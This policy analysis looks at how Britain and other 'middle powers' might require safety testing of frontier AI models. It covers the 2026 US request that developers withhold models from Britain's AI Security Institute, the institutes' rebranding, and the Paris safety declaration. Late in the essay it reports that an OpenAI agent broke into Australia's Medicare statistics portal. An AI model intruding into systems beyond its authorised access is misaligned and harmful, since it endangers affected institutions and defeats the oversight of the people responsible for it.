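The MPs who rebelled over Huawei are harder to predict. Those who distrusted Beijing have no similar reason to distrust OpenAI, and may think that safety tests would slow the West down in a race with China. Those who mainly disliked depending on a foreign supplier might support the tests.

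Phone operators had to replace equipment they had already paid for, whereas a model's developer would bear most of the cost of testing it. British businesses would object much more strongly to a ban on a model they used every day than to a test of it. Data-centre investors and the ministers trying to attract them would probably be the main domestic opponents of a testing law.

Some groups that played little part in the Huawei decision also support safety conditions, including AI researchers and some developers. OpenAI has asked governments to make some safety measures compulsory. But developers may not support a rule that one host country writes alone, because they generally prefer a single set of rules.

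### The White House and the British testers

In September 2026 Britain learned how easily the US government could interrupt its tests. Earlier warnings included the voluntary American framework of June, under which the US government would see the most advanced models before any other "trusted partner", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A classified threshold determined which models this covered.

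Later that month, the administration cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government was also approving who could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

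In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but did not give it to AISI. On 22 September, the day President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy.

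Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that American officials said they wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Trump said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

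The companies did not resist publicly. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

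On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. Butcher says the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change. American officials may just have finished their own tests, in which case AISI had only been waiting its turn.

Narayan prepared a speech for the next day warning that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. He planned to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related breaches. Those duties on operators would not give AISI any right to test a model.

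### Depending on two kinds of consent

The American concern about security was reasonable. If a model can find unknown flaws in government systems, officials will want to fix those flaws before more people get access to it. Every organisation with access also adds some risk of a leak. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

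But British hospitals and banks may have the same flaws as American ones, and a delay leaves them with less time to prepare. The two governments could have tested the models at the same time. The official's point that the companies are American is about who controls the technology, not whether British testers could handle a model safely.

The practical damage was probably limited. The two newspaper reports were seventeen days apart, although AISI began losing access earlier, with Mythos 5.1. If the request covered the models launched on 22 September, British testers could still have used the publicly sold versions, but they would have missed the chance to report problems before the launch and to test versions without safeguards.

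The episode showed that AISI needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government. A request from Washington was enough, without an order. The companies had strong reasons to agree after the licensing order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

A British law requiring access would have helped somewhat, because American officials would have known they were asking a company to break an ally's rules. But they could have responded with a formal export restriction, which the developers would almost certainly have obeyed.

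Keeping data centres in Britain does not solve this problem either. Researchers quoted by the University of Oxford (2026) found that foreign cloud companies own most of Britain's computing infrastructure and operate it through a "control plane", the software that manages the servers. If those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers could become unusable even though they were still in Britain.

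Britain's best protection may be a written agreement with the United States. It could let both countries test a model at the same time, or limit any delay to two weeks unless American officials explained a specific danger. A future president could withdraw from it, but withdrawing would be more visible than a private request to two companies.

### From safety institutes to security institutes

Both governments had already moved their testing bodies towards security. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and on 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would prioritise risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris.

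The American institute went further on 3 June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to test for national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence. It was also to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

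That last duty could conflict with CAISI's work on testing. Its testers, who have worked with AISI on Chinese models, could help Canada or Britain design a good model evaluation. But if Canada made the evaluation compulsory for American developers, CAISI might have to argue against the rule.

### What security language gains

There is a good case for describing safety work as security, because governments fund security even when budgets are tight, and politicians who dislike regulation often support defence against hackers and terrorists. Stan quotes Bloomberg as describing AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

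The AI Security Institute (AISI) continued much of its earlier work after its name changed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it has tested models since November 2023, so much of this testing began under the old name. The institute also expanded some research on unintended behaviour. In July 2025, it and several partners launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

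A focus on security may also have saved the American institute from closure. The Trump administration was hostile to the idea of AI safety when it took office, but it renamed the institute instead of closing it. Within a year, the government was expanding its tests. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said that updated versions of its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

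The change followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could break into computers. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. The model's hacking ability had apparently persuaded them when years of more general warnings about AI had not.

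### What security language loses

Security language can also narrow what an institute studies. An institute that has to justify each project as a security matter will get money more easily to test models for bioweapons knowledge than to research biased medical advice. AISI's research on models that flatter their users shows that a security institute can still study subtler problems, but those projects may be cut first when money is short.

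Security also gives officials a reason to withhold information. The White House office that held meetings in spring 2026 about the dangers of advanced models later asked developers to keep models from British testers. RUSI sees a broader "securitisation" of frontier AI, in which decisions about access move out of open politics. For example, when a threshold is classified, nobody outside the government can judge whether it is too high or too low.

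Governments may also use safety concerns against their rivals. Anthropic warned in September 2026 about AI getting out of control. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take the warning seriously but not use it to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. CAISI's tests of Chinese models can inform customers everywhere, but they are less persuasive because CAISI also has a duty to protect American companies from foreign rules.

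Britain's name change seems to have done more good than harm. It helped keep a capable testing team, whose work still covers accidents as well as attacks. The American version is more troubling because it includes a duty to oppose foreign regulation. A country setting up a new institute could use the word "security" to get funding and still make protecting public safety and publishing results part of the institute's legal duties.

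### The Paris call

Supporters of safety conditions have begun to organise internationally. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, researchers and executives, many of them by video, who produced the declaration that Canada joined. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Early press reports named only six. The companies involved include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

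The declaration contains more than general statements about responsibility, although many of its promises have loopholes:

| Subject | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Few countries have such standards |
| Outside tests | Developers will support independent evaluations | Only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements |
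| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to stop models, including during training and internal use | Nobody has to check that they work |
| Incidents | Signatories will share information and build early warning systems | They will only explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | No deadline |

The promise about standards could be the most useful for a host country. If Canada set a standard for hacking tests, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse after signing a promise of strict compliance. The shutdown promise also covers models that a company never releases, which most existing laws do not cover.

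The promise about outside tests would not have prevented the September episode, because a developer could say that letting the US government test first was one of its "existing arrangements". The declaration does not say which country's authority prevails when two disagree.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the Paris Call too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories set no shared limit beyond which a model would be too dangerous. Josh Scott of BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, also notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. These criticisms are fair, although a declaration with binding limits would probably have attracted fewer companies.

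The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and Germany, South Korea and Australia are not on the Dutch government's list. Britain did sign, a change from February 2025, when it and the United States stayed out of the Paris declaration.

### Can middle powers act together?

Britain has presented itself as well placed to organise international cooperation. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said that AISI's test of Mythos had made many other countries want to learn from the institute.

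Think tanks have encouraged middle powers to cooperate on AI. In June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argued that earlier cyber crises had shown that middle powers are stronger together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that together they can preserve some real choice over technology. In October, after the White House had interrupted the British tests, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) said that middle powers recognised the need to cooperate and that Britain should advance the effort.

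William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, suggests that middle powers reform existing institutions, agree on norms for new threats, form smaller networks of willing countries and build up their own capabilities. Smaller networks seem the most promising for AI tests, because a few countries with good testers could agree on a common method without waiting for everyone else.

Such a group could also agree to support any member that loses access to models. If a developer withheld a model from AISI, the other members could postpone approvals for the company's new data centres until it resumed the tests. This would give the developer a reason to argue with its government. But it would also punish a company for obeying Washington, and the US might respond with tariffs. The members would therefore have to decide beforehand how much retaliation they could tolerate.

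These countries' interests also differ. France and Canada have their own developers, and Scott's article links to a report that Canada plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. A government with money in a developer might hesitate to apply a strict test to that developer. Bahrain may want Gulf data centres more than a say over what runs in them, while Sierra Leone has little computing capacity to use as leverage.

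Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to pursue common safety standards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) supports using the presidency to seek guardrails but says that Britain needs the US and China. Unlike the Paris call, the G20 includes both countries, but it works by consensus, so either could block a strong text.

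### Australia's anger and Washington's change of tone

A serious incident can create support that years of reports do not. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that rapid progress on global AI governance might require a crisis. It recommended that governments prepare by setting up diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones", and that developers expand trusted ways of sharing information with governments.

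Australia had a smaller version of such a crisis when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. The prime minister publicly criticised OpenAI, an important American investor, and the government accepted every recommendation of its review. Britain, by contrast, acted against Huawei without evidence of sabotage, because it feared what Beijing might later order the company to do.

Ministers' anger is limited evidence of public opinion. The agent apparently saw no patient records, and voters may lose interest before Australia's planned laws reach parliament in 2027. Australia's absence from the Paris list suggests that an incident at home does not automatically lead a government to join an international effort.

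The Straits Times says that Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements but now appears to be changing his position. On 9 October his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The reversal on British testing came two days later.

This makes safety conditions easier for host countries to defend, since American officials can hardly call incident reports unreasonable while demanding them at home. But an administration that takes AI risks seriously may also want tighter control over who sees the models, as happened in September. Host countries should therefore not assume that American support for testing means American consent to foreign tests.

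### Will hosts put investment first?

Sceptics think host governments will drop safety conditions whenever these conflict with investment or access to the best models. British Progress argues in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Britain should concentrate on leverage. It wants both Washington and the developers to have a commercial and strategic interest in continuing British access to AI, and it wants Britain to be able to cope if that access ends.

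Seeking access to frontier models is sensible, because a country without it would have little influence over them. But that influence is useful only if the government is sometimes willing to use it. If ministers treat every safety request as a threat to access, the country will have talent and data centres but no better protection from a dangerous model.

Good evidence supports the sceptics. Britain's 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered investment, public services and safety research, but did not bind the company to anything. A host acting alone also bears the whole burden of a safety condition, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. An official who attracts a data centre can point to jobs the next year, whereas a successful safety test produces no visible event.

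The Huawei case shows that a government can change its priorities quickly. In January 2020 British ministers put cheaper and faster 5G ahead of a ban, but by July they had accepted years of delay and costs of up to £2 billion to impose one. The United States had pressed for that ban, whereas it would probably oppose a condition on American AI firms, so supporters of such a condition would need a larger domestic coalition or the backing of several other countries.

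Britain dealt with phone operators' objections to its Huawei ban by giving them seven years to comply, which made the ban much less disruptive for BT and Vodafone. A government that wants to require testing of AI models could similarly announce the requirement well before it takes effect, begin with the few most capable models, and promise developers a quick decision. Seven years would be far too long for AI, but even six months' notice would let companies plan their releases around the tests.
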